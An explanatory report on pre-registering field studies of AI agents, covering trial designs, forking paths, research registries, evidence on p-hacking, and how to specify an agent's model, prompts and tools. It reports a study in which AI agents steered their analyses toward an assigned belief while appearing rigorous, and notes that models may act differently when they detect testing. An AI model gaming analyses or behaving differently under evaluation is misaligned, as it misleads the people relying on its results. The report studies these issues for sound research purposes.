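# Pre-registering field studies of deployed AI agents: what the plan must fix in advance and how to check it

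## What a field study of an AI agent is, and why its plan should be fixed first

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses tools to take actions over several steps, such as looking up an order or placing a phone call. A field study tests an agent while it does real work for real users, whereas a benchmark uses prepared tasks and a simulation uses invented customers. Firms use field studies to decide what to buy, and policymakers use them to judge how agents will affect jobs and safety. Researchers pre-register a field study by publishing, before anyone has seen the results, what they will measure and how they will analyse it.

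Between March and June 2025, PSG Global Solutions, a firm that recruits customer-service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies, let an AI voice agent conduct many of its job interviews. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports the results. Of 70,884 applications, 67,056 were eligible, and a computer assigned each of those to one of three groups, or arms: 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter, 40,103 to an interview with the voice agent, and 13,396 to a choice between the two. The agent followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and disclosed at the start of the call that it was an AI. In every arm, a human recruiter then reviewed the interview and the applicant's test scores and decided whether to make an offer, so the trial tested the agent only as an interviewer.

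Random assignment uses a draw to place applicants in arms, so neither applicants nor recruiters can choose. With thousands of people in each arm, the arms are similar on average in age, skill, motivation and all other traits, so a later difference in outcomes comes from either the interviewer or chance. In the arm where applicants could choose their interviewer, 78% picked the AI, and they had lower language and analytical scores than those who picked a human. Comparing these two groups would therefore have mixed the interviewer's effect with differences between the applicants.

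An outcome is anything a study measures to compare its arms. The main outcomes here were job offers, job starts and whether the new hire was still in the job a month later. Offers went to 9.73% of applications in the AI arm and 8.70% in the human arm, a difference of 1.03 percentage points, or 12% more offers. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* gave general readers the 12% figure. Job starts were 18% higher in the AI arm, and one-month retention was 17% higher. When the firm asked its recruiters to predict the result, only 15% expected the AI to bring more offers. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the productivity of the people hired did not decline.

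### The main designs, and who runs them

The voice trial compares an agent with human workers doing the same job. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, made a similar comparison between teams. They randomly assigned 2,234 participants to human-human or human-AI teams that made advertisements, then ran the ads on the social network X to see how the public responded.

Another design randomly gives some people access to an agent and leaves the rest without it. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe an August 2024 trial on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, in which 302 customer-service workers supervised an agent that handled some standard requests, while 345 colleagues continued to answer every chat themselves. People given access to an agent may not use it, but dropping them from the analysis would undo the random assignment.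 In *Selling in the Wild*, a test of a sales agent on 100 websites, Tannenbaum (2026) therefore counted visitors who never opened the chat window along with those who did.

In a natural experiment, researchers use a change that reached some groups earlier than others, without controlling who got it when. *When Less Is More* (2026) is an example about AI use in general. A company lowered its target for staff use of AI from 200 queries to 100, branch by branch, and the researchers compared branches that had switched with branches that had not. The comparison is valid only if the branches would otherwise have followed similar trends. Researchers can check whether past trends were similar, but they cannot guarantee this condition as random assignment would.

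*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) defines log analysis as the systematic study of an agent's inputs, actions and outputs. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, in this way. Logs are very good at showing how people use an agent, but without a comparison arm they can't show what would have happened if those people hadn't had the agent.

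The vendor, the firm that deploys the agent or an outsider can run any of these studies. Tannenbaum works for the vendor, Javo, and found that its agent raised revenue per visitor by 10% compared with no agent. Alibaba ran the Taobao trial on its own workers, and an Alibaba employee co-wrote the paper. Jabarian and Henkel are academics, but they depended on their host, PSG, which set the share of applicants in each arm and supplied the data. Their paper discloses that Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study. These ties don't suggest that anyone bent a result, but they give the reader a reason to ask which decisions were made before the data came in.

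### What the reader has to take on trust

Take the 12% again. To accept it at face value, a reader has to trust that the researchers settled at least these points without knowing how they would affect the answer:

- Which arms to compare. The headline sets AI against human and leaves out the arm with a choice, so it rests on 53,660 applications, as the review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) notes.
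- Which applicants count. In 5% of the AI interviews the applicant refused to go on talking to an AI, and in 7% the agent had technical trouble. Leaving those interviews out could flatter the agent.
- Which outcome leads. Offers rose, but applicants also rated the AI interviews as less natural.
- How long a new hire must stay to count as retained.
- When the trial ends.
- Which statistical test to use, and whether to pool telephone interviews with those at the firm's offices.

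Jabarian and Henkel fixed most of this in advance. Their plan, *The Cognitive, Behavioral, and Strategic Impacts of Voice AI*, filed on 7 March 2025, specified the comparison, the restriction to applicants invited to interview, a three-month run and the tests. But it listed nine "key outcome variables" without ranking them, and it included retention without giving a number of days. They later used one month. The firm itself uses that period, so it does not appear to have been chosen to suit the results, but readers could not have determined it from the plan.

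### How often chance produces a finding

An invented example helps show why leaving choices open is a problem. A firm has 40 customer-support teams. It randomly assigns 20 of them to work with an AI support agent for 12 weeks, and the other 20 continue without it. The outcome is the share of tickets (customer requests) that a team resolves correctly, which is 70% without the agent.

Even if the agent has no effect, the two groups' results will still differ, because one team has an easy month and another loses its best person. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the agent had no effect. People often misread it as the probability that the agent has no effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. A false positive is a significant result where there is no effect. Statistical power is the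 probability that a study will find an effect of a given size if the effect is real, so a study with 80% power to detect a rise from 70% to 75% would miss such a rise one time in five.

With a 5% threshold, a single test of a useless agent has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. Two independent tests both find nothing with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. For 20 independent outcomes the chance of at least one false positive is

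1 − 0.95²⁰ = 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, or 64%.

A support firm can easily end up running 20 tests. It might track five outcomes (correct resolution, handling time, reopened tickets, customer ratings and escalations) and look at each for four groups (all staff, new staff, the night shift and the largest client). Because these tests overlap, the chance of at least one false positive is lower than the 64% expected from 20 independent tests, but it is still far above 5%.

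The same calculation for the nine outcomes in the interview trial gives 37%, which is again too high because the outcomes overlap (for example, only people who get an offer can start a job). This doesn't undermine the main finding, because the p-value for job offers was below 0.001, and nine chances at a one-in-a-thousand event add up to less than 1%.

Even when effects are real, researchers can also choose which ones to emphasize. On Taobao, Wang and colleagues found that chats became 3.2% shorter overall, with no significant change in customer ratings or in how often customers came back with the same problem. Ratings fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale for the 5.8% of chats that were simple enough for the agent, and rose by 0.091 for the rest, apparently because workers had more attention to spare. A vendor could truthfully emphasize the speed, and a trade union the ratings. Researchers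 can avoid choosing the headline after seeing the results only if they name a primary outcome beforehand, meaning the one measure (or the few) that will decide whether the main claim holds.

### The garden of forking paths

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that letting the data influence the choice of analysis can make a p-value misleading even when an honest researcher runs only one test. Write y for the data and φ for the choices in an analysis, such as whom to exclude, how to code the answers, and which subgroup to look at. A researcher who fixes φ in advance computes the test statistic T(y; φ), and the p-value has its usual meaning. Someone who fishes computes many versions and reports the best. A researcher between these two cases computes T(y; φ(y)), running one analysis but one that would have been different had the data looked different.

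This can easily happen at the support firm. Suppose a manager looks at billing tickets and technical tickets, two groups of about equal size, and sees a larger gap for billing. The manager recalls that the agent has a good refund tool, concludes that it should help with billing, and tests billing alone. Had the gap been larger for technical tickets, the manager would have recalled that the agent can search the product manual and tested those instead. The manager runs only one test, has a sensible reason for choosing it, and hides nothing. But if the agent in fact does nothing, that test has a 1 − 0.95² chance of coming out significant, which is 9.75%, almost double the nominal 5%.

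Gelman and Loken add that such choices matter most when effects are small, samples are small and measurements are noisy. These conditions fit a study of 40 support teams better than one of 53,660 job applications.

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents a survey dataset and asked whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. They described some agents as favouring immigration and others as opposing it, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds and picked one to report. The two groups began with nearly identical estimates, but as they saw results, each moved towards its own belief, much as 42 human research teams had done with the same data. The groups still disagreed when the researchers scrambled the data so that there was nothing to find. This is closer to fishing than the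 manager's single test, since the agents could see all 100 results before choosing. Little of this showed afterwards, which should worry readers. Reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics looked at 40 of the agents' analyses, on this question and three others, and in 78% of them a majority of reviewers found no major error.

Each of those analyses took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. Vaccaro's (2026) central argument in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* is that when another run costs cents, searching for a result becomes routine and leaves no trace. Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of one experiment on anchoring (the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate) in language models, and the results ranged from strong anchoring to the reverse effect. A 12-week trial in 40 teams is too expensive to repeat like that, but the pilot before it and the analysis after it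 are cheap enough to repeat many times.

### Registration and the pre-analysis plan

A registration is a public, time-stamped record of a study's existence and basic design. A pre-analysis plan details the hypotheses, outcomes and analysis, which the researchers fix before they see the results. Researchers often file the two together. For *Voice AI and Job Interviews*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) registered their trial with the American Economic Association on 6 March 2025 and uploaded the plan the next day, as the trial was starting.

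A plan also separates confirmatory analysis, which tests hypotheses the researchers stated in advance, from exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns in the data and produces hypotheses to test later. If the support firm registers correct resolution as its primary outcome and then notices that the night shift gained most, the finding may well be true. But its p-value can't be interpreted in the usual way, and the firm needs fresh data to test it. Vaccaro notes that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than others, as one would expect if plans remove some false positives.

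The plan must do more than name the outcome. When Miao and colleagues fixed in advance the exact quantity that every agent had to estimate, the camps' estimates still differed because the agents could choose the sample, control variables and model. For the support firm, "share of tickets correctly resolved" leaves open whether a ticket that the customer abandons counts, who judges whether a resolution is correct, whether that person knows which teams had the agent, and how to treat the figures of a team whose agent is down for a week.

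## Registries and pre-analysis plans: what they require and what they have achieved

A registry is a database that stores study plans and records when each one arrived. Readers cannot rely on a dated plan kept only on a researcher's own computer, because the researcher could have rewritten it after seeing the results. Researchers who test AI agents mostly use registries that medical researchers, economists and psychologists built for their own studies. How much readers can learn from a registration depends heavily on the registry.

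### Medical trials

Medicine has the strictest rules. The leading medical journals coordinate their policies through the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. Its policy, set out in *Clinical Trials*, is that editors should consider a trial for publication only if the researchers registered it publicly by the time the first patient consented to take part. The rule quickly increased registration. According to *Clinical trial registration*, an article in the *Medical Journal of Australia*, ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's registry, held 13,153 trials before the policy and 22,714 one month after it took effect.

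Researchers must complete 24 fields, and the editors treat a registration as inadequate if any field is missing or uninformative. The compulsory items in ClinicalTrials.gov's guide to its fields, *Protocol Registration Data Element Definitions for Interventional and Observational Studies* (2021), include the arms, the interventions, the number of participants, and a title and time frame for each primary outcome. If Jabarian and Henkel had registered their interview trial there with retention as a primary outcome, they would have had to state how many days a new hire must stay to count as retained.

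US regulations also require researchers to submit a statistical analysis plan, but only along with the results, and let them black out trade secrets, as CU Anschutz's *Requirements for Submitting the Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020) explains. Results are due one year after the last measurement of the primary outcome, according to slides by COGR, an association of American research institutions. The details of the analysis may therefore become public only when the data are in, although the registered outcomes are public from the start. Readers can follow edits to the registry entry in its "History of Changes" (UW Clinical Trials, *ClinicalTrials.gov FAQs*).

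The journals are stricter than the law on two points. US law allows registration up to 21 days after the first participant enrols, which is too late for the journals. ClinicalTrials.gov also lets makers of medical devices keep an entry hidden in a "lock box" until the device is approved, and the editors do not accept hidden entries.

Some studies of AI agents fall under these rules. The editors' definition of a clinical trial includes changes to how a hospital delivers care, if researchers assign people to them and measure a health outcome. By this definition, a hospital is running a clinical trial if it gives some wards an agent to make follow-up calls and then compares how well the patients recover.

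### The economists' registry

The American Economic Association (AEA) opened its registry in 2013. *In Praise of Moderation* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2020) reports that it held 3,165 trials in January 2020, and McKenzie's talk *Pre-registration and trial design* (2025) puts the number at over 10,000. The registry accepts only randomized trials in the social sciences, so researchers have to register natural experiments and analyses of logs elsewhere.

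The AEA RCT Registry's *Registration Guidelines* list compulsory fields that include the start and end dates, outcomes, experimental design, ethics approval, and the planned number of observations and of clusters (groups assigned together, such as a support team). A pre-analysis plan is optional. A reviewer checks that the entry is eligible, clear and consistent, but does not judge the quality of the research. An orange clock icon marks trials registered before the intervention began. The AEA's journals require every randomized trial to be registered, but they accept retrospective registration.

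Researchers can hide some fields, and the plan, until the trial is complete, according to *Trial registration*, a guide from J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomized trials. This is useful because support staff who read that a study will count reopened tickets might stop reopening them. On the listed end date, the registry emails the researchers a reminder to publish what they hid, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *AEA RCT Registry*. Some do publish it. For example, a change log at the AEA RCT Registry (2026) shows that one plan was switched from hidden to public on 9 January 2026.

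The AEA RCT Registry keeps every version of an entry. But according to its *FAQs*, when researchers replace an uploaded document, readers see only that it changed, and must download both versions and compare them to find out how. The pre-analysis plan is usually an uploaded document, so edits to it, which matter most, are the hardest to spot.

### OSF and AsPredicted

The Open Science Framework (OSF), run by the nonprofit Center for Open Science, accepts studies of any design and offers several registration forms. The standard form is detailed and, according to a copy on the document-writing site Overleaf, requires researchers to say whether the data already exist. The loosest, *Open-Ended Registration*, requires only a title, a description, the contributors, a licence, a subject and an uploaded file. The file need not be a plan, so a study can be called "preregistered on OSF" without having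 one. No outsider reviews most submissions. If the study's own administrators do nothing, OSF approves the submission automatically after 48 hours, according to its *Registration and Preregistration FAQ’s*.

An OSF registration can stay private for up to four years before it becomes public. Nobody can edit or delete it. Authors can file an update, which appears as a new version with the changes highlighted, but they can't replace the attached files. If they withdraw a registration, a public notice and the basic details remain. These rules make OSF safer than the AEA registry for storing the plan document. A research team could register the trial with the AEA, where other economists will look for it, and link to a frozen plan on OSF.

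Since 16 November 2026, researchers have not been able to create new OSF "projects", the workspaces where many kept their data and code. The Center for Open Science attributes this to a shortage of funding in *OSF is Changing* and says that preregistration will continue. A team starting now needs to store its grading instructions, analysis code and access records elsewhere and link to them from the registration.

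AsPredicted is the simplest of the four. Wharton Credibility Lab's *Making Open Research Easy* describes it as nine questions whose answers form a short, time-stamped document. The questions, reproduced in OSF's *Preregistration Template from AsPredicted.org*, cover the hypothesis, how the researcher will measure each key outcome, the exact analyses, the rules for excluding observations, the sample size, and whether any data already exist.

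AsPredicted's weakness is secrecy. An entry stays private unless an author publishes it, after which nobody can modify it, as ZBW's *Three in One for Open Science* (2025) explains. There is also no searchable directory, according to ZBW's *AsPredicted*. A vendor could register a trial at each of five clients and publish only the entry for the one that went well. The time stamp on that entry would be genuine, but readers would have no way of discovering the other four trials.

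Nobody wrote these forms with AI agents in mind, which is the gap that Vaccaro's template for experiments with agents is meant to fill.

### The EU's register of real-world tests

Under Article 60 of the European Union's AI Act, a company that tests a high-risk AI system on real users before putting it on the market must register the test. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes evaluating job candidates, so a European trial of a new interviewing agent like PSG's would probably qualify. The list does not include ordinary customer support.

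The company must submit a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan is generally considered approved. The test may run for up to six months and can be extended once for another six. The company must also register the test in an EU database. The entry contains an identification number, the names of the companies involved, a description of the system and a summary of the testing plan, and it must record whether the company suspended or ended the test. The compulsory items don't include hypotheses, a primary outcome or a statistical analysis.

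Only the authorities and the European Commission can see this information unless the company agrees to publish the entry. Article 60 therefore helps regulators supervise tests, but it is no substitute for public registration.

The Act's original timetable made Article 60 apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for this class of high-risk system to December 2027 at the latest. The proposed delay applied to the chapter that defines high-risk systems and sets requirements for them, but Article 60 is in a different chapter. The delay may therefore not cover registration, so a company should ask the national authority which duties apply at the time of its test.

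### Whether registration has reduced false findings

Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, examined the 15,992 test statistics in the results tables of 314 articles reporting randomized trials, published in 15 leading economics journals from 2018 to 2021. They looked for p-hacking, which means adjusting or selecting analyses until a p-value falls below the threshold, and publication bias, which means that significant results are more likely to be published.

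They counted 83 of the trials as pre-registered, and 44 of these had a pre-analysis plan. Their definition was generous and included any trial registered before its end date. Only 29 were registered before they started.

The method compares how many results fall just above and just below the threshold for statistical significance. Brodeur and colleagues divided each estimated effect by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, to obtain a z-statistic. A z-statistic beyond 1.96 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. Nothing about the real world changes at 1.96, so without interference about as many results should fall just above it as just below. A surplus just above suggests that researchers adjusted their analyses to reach significance, or that journals rejected results that were not significant.

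Registration by itself made no visible difference on either of two measures. The first, the "caliper test", compares how many results fall just above and just below the significance threshold. Among the 3,870 results with test statistics between 1.46 and 2.46, the share above the threshold was only about 2 percentage points lower in pre-registered trials than in the others, and chance could easily explain the gap (p = 0.449). The second measure is how much more likely significant results are to be published than non-significant ones. They were an estimated 1.65 times as likely in pre-registered trials and 1.67 times as likely in the rest.

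Among the pre-registered trials, however, those with a pre-analysis plan showed fewer signs of p-hacking and publication bias than those without. In the caliper test, the share of results that were just significant at the 5% level was about 10 percentage points lower for trials with a plan, and four of the five estimates of this difference were statistically significant. There was no difference at the looser 10% level. Significant results were 1.38 times as likely to be published as non-significant ones with a plan, and 2.09 times as likely without one.

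The comparison of registered trials with and without a plan calls for caution. Brodeur and colleagues did not pre-register it, and they call it exploratory. It is also small, comparing 44 articles with 39. Researchers chose whether to write a plan, so careful researchers may both write plans and avoid p-hacking. And when Brodeur and colleagues added trials that were not pre-registered, those with a plan did no better than the unregistered ones. Plans may help, or trials registered without a plan may be an unusually poor group, perhaps because some researchers register only to satisfy a journal.

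They also warn that the link might not hold if journals required plans. They invoke a variant of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being useful once people have to meet it. A researcher who doesn't want a plan but needs one to publish can write a vague one.

Vague registrations are common. A researcher might register "health outcomes", for example, rather than the incidence of cardiac arrest. About a third of the results in the pre-registered articles concerned outcomes missing from the registration, as did every main result in eight of the articles. Trials with specific registrations showed no clear sign of less p-hacking than those with vague ones.

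Two audits of registrations and pre-analysis plans help explain why registration alone does so little. *Research Registries* (Abrams, Libgober and List, 2020) estimates that over 90% of randomized trials in economics were never registered. Only half of the registered trials were registered before the intervention began, and most of those early registrations had too little detail to help a reader much. *Pre-Analysis Plans: An Early Stocktaking* (Ofosu and Posner, 2021) examines 195 plans from 2011 to 2016, checking, among other things, whether each plan stated a clear hypothesis, defined its main variables precisely enough to prevent later adjustment, and specified the statistical model. The plans varied widely in quality, and many left room for adjustments they were supposed to prevent.

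Results from medicine are also mixed. Brodeur and colleagues cite work by Fang and coauthors, who found no change in p-values near the threshold after medical journals began to require registration. They also cite Oostrom (2022), who found that registration requirements reduced the tendency of drug trials to favour their sponsors. Oostrom's finding is more relevant to AI agents, because many field studies depend on the vendor or the firm that bought the agent.

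### How detailed a plan should be

In *Reshaping Institutions* (2012), Casey, Glennerster and Miguel gave the best-known demonstration of how a pre-analysis plan can prevent selective reporting. They studied a project in Sierra Leone that gave grants to villages and required women and other marginalised groups to take part in decisions, and they measured more than 300 outcomes. Following their plan, they found that the project improved local public goods and the village economy but did not durably change how villages governed themselves. They then showed that, by picking a handful of outcomes, they could have claimed either that the project had strengthened local institutions or that it had weakened them. Researchers studying an agent can easily draw as many outcomes from its logs.

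Olken, in *Promises and Perils of Pre-Analysis Plans* (2015), accepts that plans limit this sort of selection but argues that the work they require grows quickly with the complexity of the study. A thorough researcher has to decide in advance what to do in every situation that might arise. If five events may or may not happen, such as staff ignoring the agent or a client withholding its data, the plan has to cover 2⁵ = 32 combinations, most of which will never occur.

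In *Pre-Analysis Plans Have Limited Upside, Especially Where Replications Are Feasible* (2015), Coffman and Niederle favor putting the effort into replication instead. They calculate that three to five replications would correct even a badly mistaken belief, including when some of the replicators are biased or careless. The argument is persuasive for laboratory experiments and cheap simulations with language models, but much less so for the support firm's 12-week trial. The vendor may well have changed the agent by the second attempt, in which case the new trial would not really be a replication.

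Banerjee, Duflo, Olken and three other economists support pre-analysis plans but think they should be short. They argue that filling in the AEA registry's fields is often enough. The host of a field experiment is usually willing to start only within a narrow window, and writing a long plan takes time away from testing the survey or checking the randomization. They also worry that if editors discount everything outside the plan, researchers will stop following up surprises. The 25 plans they sampled at random ranged from one page to thirty, so researchers had no shared idea of what a plan was.

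Their remedy is to report the plan's results separately from the research paper. The researchers write a "populated" plan, a short public report that gives each promised result or explains why they could not produce it. The paper can then concentrate on what they learned. This is a good idea, and at least one team has adopted it, adding a "Populated Pre-analysis Plan" to a completed trial in January 2026 (AEA RCT Registry, 2026).

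Brodeur and colleagues found that trials with only the registry fields looked no better than unregistered ones, which casts doubt on the claim that those fields are often enough. Banerjee and colleagues could reply that the fields work if researchers fill them in precisely, and that most don't, but the existing evidence can't settle the question.

For AI agents the disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Banerjee and colleagues themselves name cases in which more detail is worthwhile. One is when researchers could measure an outcome in several ways, such as whether an agent "resolved" a ticket. Another is when differences between subgroups matter, as they did on Taobao. A third is when someone involved has a stake in the result. In that case a plan also protects the researchers, who can point to it if the vendor asks for a more flattering analysis. Most field studies of agents meet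 at least two of these conditions.

The sensible compromise is a short plan that precisely defines the primary outcome and the main comparison, and states what the researchers have not yet decided. Arnold Ventures (2025), an American philanthropic funder, generally expects plans of no more than six pages, which seems about right. The plan can still list other outcomes as exploratory. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *AsPredicted*, point out that this protects honest researchers, because a reviewer who sees three outcomes in the data can check that the researchers always intended only one as the main test. Researchers who want firmer protection can submit the plan to a journal as a registered report, which reviewers assess before the results exist.

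### What "before the data" means for an agent

Most registries assume that data do not exist until the researcher collects them, but in a company they usually exist already. The support firm's ticket system has recorded every request for years, its managers check a dashboard of resolution rates each morning, and the vendor logs everything the agent does. The firm could never write a plan that preceded all data, but if the plan only had to precede the final analysis, the firm could watch the results for 11 weeks and register in the twelfth.

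Center for Open Science's *Future-proof your research. Preregister your next study* offers a more useful scale, with four points at which researchers can still register:

- The data do not exist.
- The data exist, but no human has observed them.
- The data exist and others have seen them, but the researchers have had no access.
- The researchers have access, but have not analysed the data in a way that bears on the plan.

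Researchers must certify which of these applies. If it is the third point or a later one, they must also explain who has seen the data and why that doesn't compromise the test. OSF has a separate form, *Secondary Data Preregistration*, for studies of existing data.

For a randomized trial of an agent, the dividing line should be the moment when anyone who can influence the plan first sees outcomes by arm. Tickets from before the random assignment can't reveal those outcomes, because there were no arms yet, and the firm should use them to learn how much teams normally differ. With tickets from after the assignment, there are two ways to learn the result without opening a table that compares the arms.

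The first way to estimate the agent's effect is to look at the overall figure. Suppose the support firm knows that its teams normally resolve 70% of tickets correctly, and the dashboard shows 73% for all 40 teams during the trial. Half of the teams have the agent, and all teams handle about the same number of tickets. If nothing else has changed, the teams without the agent are still at 70%, so the teams with it must be at about 76%. The manager can therefore estimate the effect at about 6 percentage points.

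The second is to read the agent's own logs. Only one arm has the agent, so anyone who reads its transcripts and sees how the tickets ended has seen that arm's outcomes. Someone has to read them, because an agent that promises refunds it can't give needs to be stopped quickly. The firm should therefore assign this monitoring to people who have no say in the plan or the analysis, and the plan should name them. The vendor's engineers also count as having seen the outcomes if they can watch the agent from their own systems.

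A natural experiment is harder to pre-register because the groups and outcomes are already in the past, and an analyst with access to the database could find the answer in an afternoon. The same problem arises when a company switched on the agent in some offices last year and now wants a study. If researchers need to explore the data before they can write a sensible plan, the Center for Open Science suggests splitting it at random, exploring one part, and registering the plan before anyone opens the other.

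A registry's time stamp proves when a document arrived, but not what its author knew at the time. Brodeur and colleagues, for example, posted their plan after collecting the test statistics but before coding which trials were pre-registered. They say they had not yet run any analysis, but because they can't prove it, they ask readers to treat their whole study as exploratory.

Companies are better placed to offer proof, because most databases can record who opened which table and when. The support firm could export this access log for the period between random assignment and registration, and publish it with account names replaced by roles. The log should cover the dashboards and the vendor's console as well as the main database. It would not record spoken conversations, and the firm could alter it because the firm keeps the log itself.

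A third party, such as a university data office or an auditor, could give better protection by holding both the outcome data and the list of which team is in which arm, and releasing them to the analysts only after the plan has a public time stamp. A simpler version, in which the firm keeps the outcome data and the third party holds only the list, is weaker because managers know which teams have the agent. In either case, the third party should sign a short statement giving the release date, so that readers can compare it with the plan's time stamp, which comes from an independent source.

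The plan should declare pilot work separately. A firm will nearly always try out an agent before a trial, and it should, but what it learns about the outcomes can shape its choice of primary outcome. If the agent did well on speed in the pilot and badly on customer ratings, readers should know this when they see that the trial's primary outcome is speed. The plan should say when and where each pilot ran, which versions of the agent the firm tried, which outcomes it looked at and what it found, and which parts of the plan changed as a result. This includes pilots the firm abandoned and tests the vendor ran elsewhere. The main analysis should exclude pilot data, since they helped to shape the plan.

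### The plan's entry on registration and timing

For the invented support firm, the entry could read as follows:

- **Registration.** AEA registry, with the plan frozen on OSF. Both are public from the day of filing. Link to each, with its time stamp.
- **Start.** Random assignment on 1 March; the agent goes live on 15 March; the plan was filed on 8 March.
- **Data that existed at filing.** All tickets up to 8 March. We used those from before 1 March to estimate how much teams differ. Nobody on the study team has opened any later ones.
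- **Who can see outcomes during the trial.** Two safety monitors, named below, who read the agent's transcripts and have no part in the analysis. The vendor can see transcripts but not ticket outcomes. The managers' dashboard is switched off for the 40 teams until the data are released.
- **Proof.** A university data office holds the outcomes and the list of arms. It will release them after the last ticket closes and publish the date. We will publish the access log for the ticket system, the dashboard and the vendor's console.
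- **Pilots.** One, in two teams, for three weeks in January, with an earlier version of the agent. We looked at handling time and correct resolution: the first fell, and the second did not clearly change. We then chose correct resolution as the primary outcome. Neither team is in the trial.
- **Interests.** The vendor supplied the agent free of charge, and read the plan before filing but could not change it.
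- **Other registrations.** Links to every other trial of this agent that the firm or the vendor has registered, or a statement that there are none.

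## Specifying the agent and planning for changes to it

In a trial, the treatment is whatever one arm receives and the other does not, such as a tablet of a stated dose in a drug trial. When the support firm gives 20 teams an AI agent, the treatment is a language model together with its instructions, its access to the firm's systems, and the staff who work with it. A change to any of these can change the result, so the plan should describe them precisely enough for another firm to set up the same agent.

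### The parts of the treatment

A model's name is rarely precise enough, because vendors sell successive versions under one name. Vendors of support products may also not disclose which model their product runs on. Vaccaro recommends giving the exact identifier (e.g. gpt-4-0125-preview, not just GPT-4), the settings that control how random the answers are, and the access date, because a provider can change a model's behaviour without renaming it. If the firm registers only a product name, it could pilot one version and test another without readers finding out.

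The system prompt is the standing set of instructions the model receives before each conversation. Small changes in wording or formatting can shift a model's behaviour, so the plan must include the exact text. Otherwise, a manager who dislikes the first week's figures could add "offer a refund if the customer seems unhappy" and improve those figures at the firm's expense.

Tools are the functions an agent can call, such as looking up an order, and permissions determine what it may do without a person's approval. An agent that can issue refunds of up to $50 will close tickets that an otherwise identical agent without that permission has to pass to a person. If the firm raises the limit halfway through the study, the resolution rate may rise because the agent can give larger refunds, not because it works better.

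Some agents also have memory, so they store notes from earlier conversations and use them later. With memory on, the agent in week 12 differs from the one in week 1. If all 20 teams share one memory, a mistake in one team's notes can spread to the other 19, and the analysis can no longer treat the teams as independent.

Usage limits cap how much computation, or how many steps, the agent can use on a ticket. Vaccaro points out that a higher limit can change an agent's strategies as well as its average performance. A vendor that lifts the cap for the trial is testing a more expensive service than the one it sells. Retry rules cover what happens when the agent fails or times out. If staff can press "try again" until an answer looks right, and the firm records only the last attempt, the data will omit the failed attempts that came before it.

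The treatment also includes the supervision and training of staff. If supervisors check every reply during the trial but only one in 20 afterwards, the trial will be a poor guide to ordinary use. A two-day course for the teams using the agent might raise their resolution rate even if the agent did nothing, so the firm should either give both arms the general part of the course or state that it is testing the agent and the course together.

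Language models sometimes detect that they are being tested and may then behave differently, so the study's prompts, tools and tickets should look like those in ordinary use.

### Vaccaro's simulation and template

Vaccaro lists 31 choices that researchers can adjust in experiments with AI agents, from the model family to the handling of refusals. The anchoring simulation shows how much such choices can matter. It combined nine models from three families with three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers:

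9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 specifications.

Vaccaro calculated an anchoring index for each model. Zero means the anchor had no effect, a positive number means the model's estimates moved towards the anchor, and a negative number means they moved away from it. Studies of people typically find values between 0.3 and 0.6, but the models' values ranged from clearly negative to above 1. A researcher could therefore pick one model that showed the effect from each of the three families and present them as evidence that the finding is robust.

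Some of this variation is legitimate, because a different question or a more distant anchor makes a different experiment, which may give a different answer. Vaccaro also presents the simulation as an illustration. It shows how much freedom researchers have, but not how often they exploit it.

Vaccaro's proposed template has fields for the exact model version, settings, limits on computation and retries, and the full text of every prompt. If the agent retrieves documents, researchers also specify the collection and how the agent searches it. For a model with downloadable weights, they give a hash, a short string that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file.

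The most useful field is pilot history, where researchers state how many prompts they tried, which models they tested, and whether the early results influenced their hypotheses. Trying 15 prompts before choosing one is normal development, but the researchers may have kept the prompt that produced the result they expected.

Researchers can also register a study in stages, with rules for moving from one stage to the next, so that they can adapt the study without inventing the rules after seeing the data. In Vaccaro's example, if accuracy in the pilot is below 20%, the researchers give the model 500 more tokens (word fragments) of context, and if it is above 90%, they switch to harder questions from a backup set. If they plan to test several models, they list them all beforehand and report every result, because a finding that holds in all three models tested is much better evidence than one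 that holds in three of six when the other three are left out.

### Does registration matter when a run costs a dollar?

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, use language models as stand-ins for people in economic experiments. In the first version, which he wrote alone, Horton argued that registration is unlikely to work for such experiments. He reasoned that a registry works because running an experiment has a fixed cost, and that the benefit of registering is hard to see when a run costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. He proposed instead publishing experiments that anyone could easily rerun, changing the wording to see whether the result holds. The February 2026 revision accepts that researchers could try prompts until one gives the desired answer, and recommends reporting results under many variations of the prompt and publishing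 the code.

Vaccaro draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact, arguing that registration has to supply the restraint that cost used to provide. Vaccaro compares this with meta-analysis, where researchers can reanalyse published studies at almost no cost and registration is now widely endorsed. Published code lets others reproduce the final experiment, but it doesn't reveal the versions the researchers abandoned. Reviewers would also have to find fragile results themselves, and they are unlikely to have the time.

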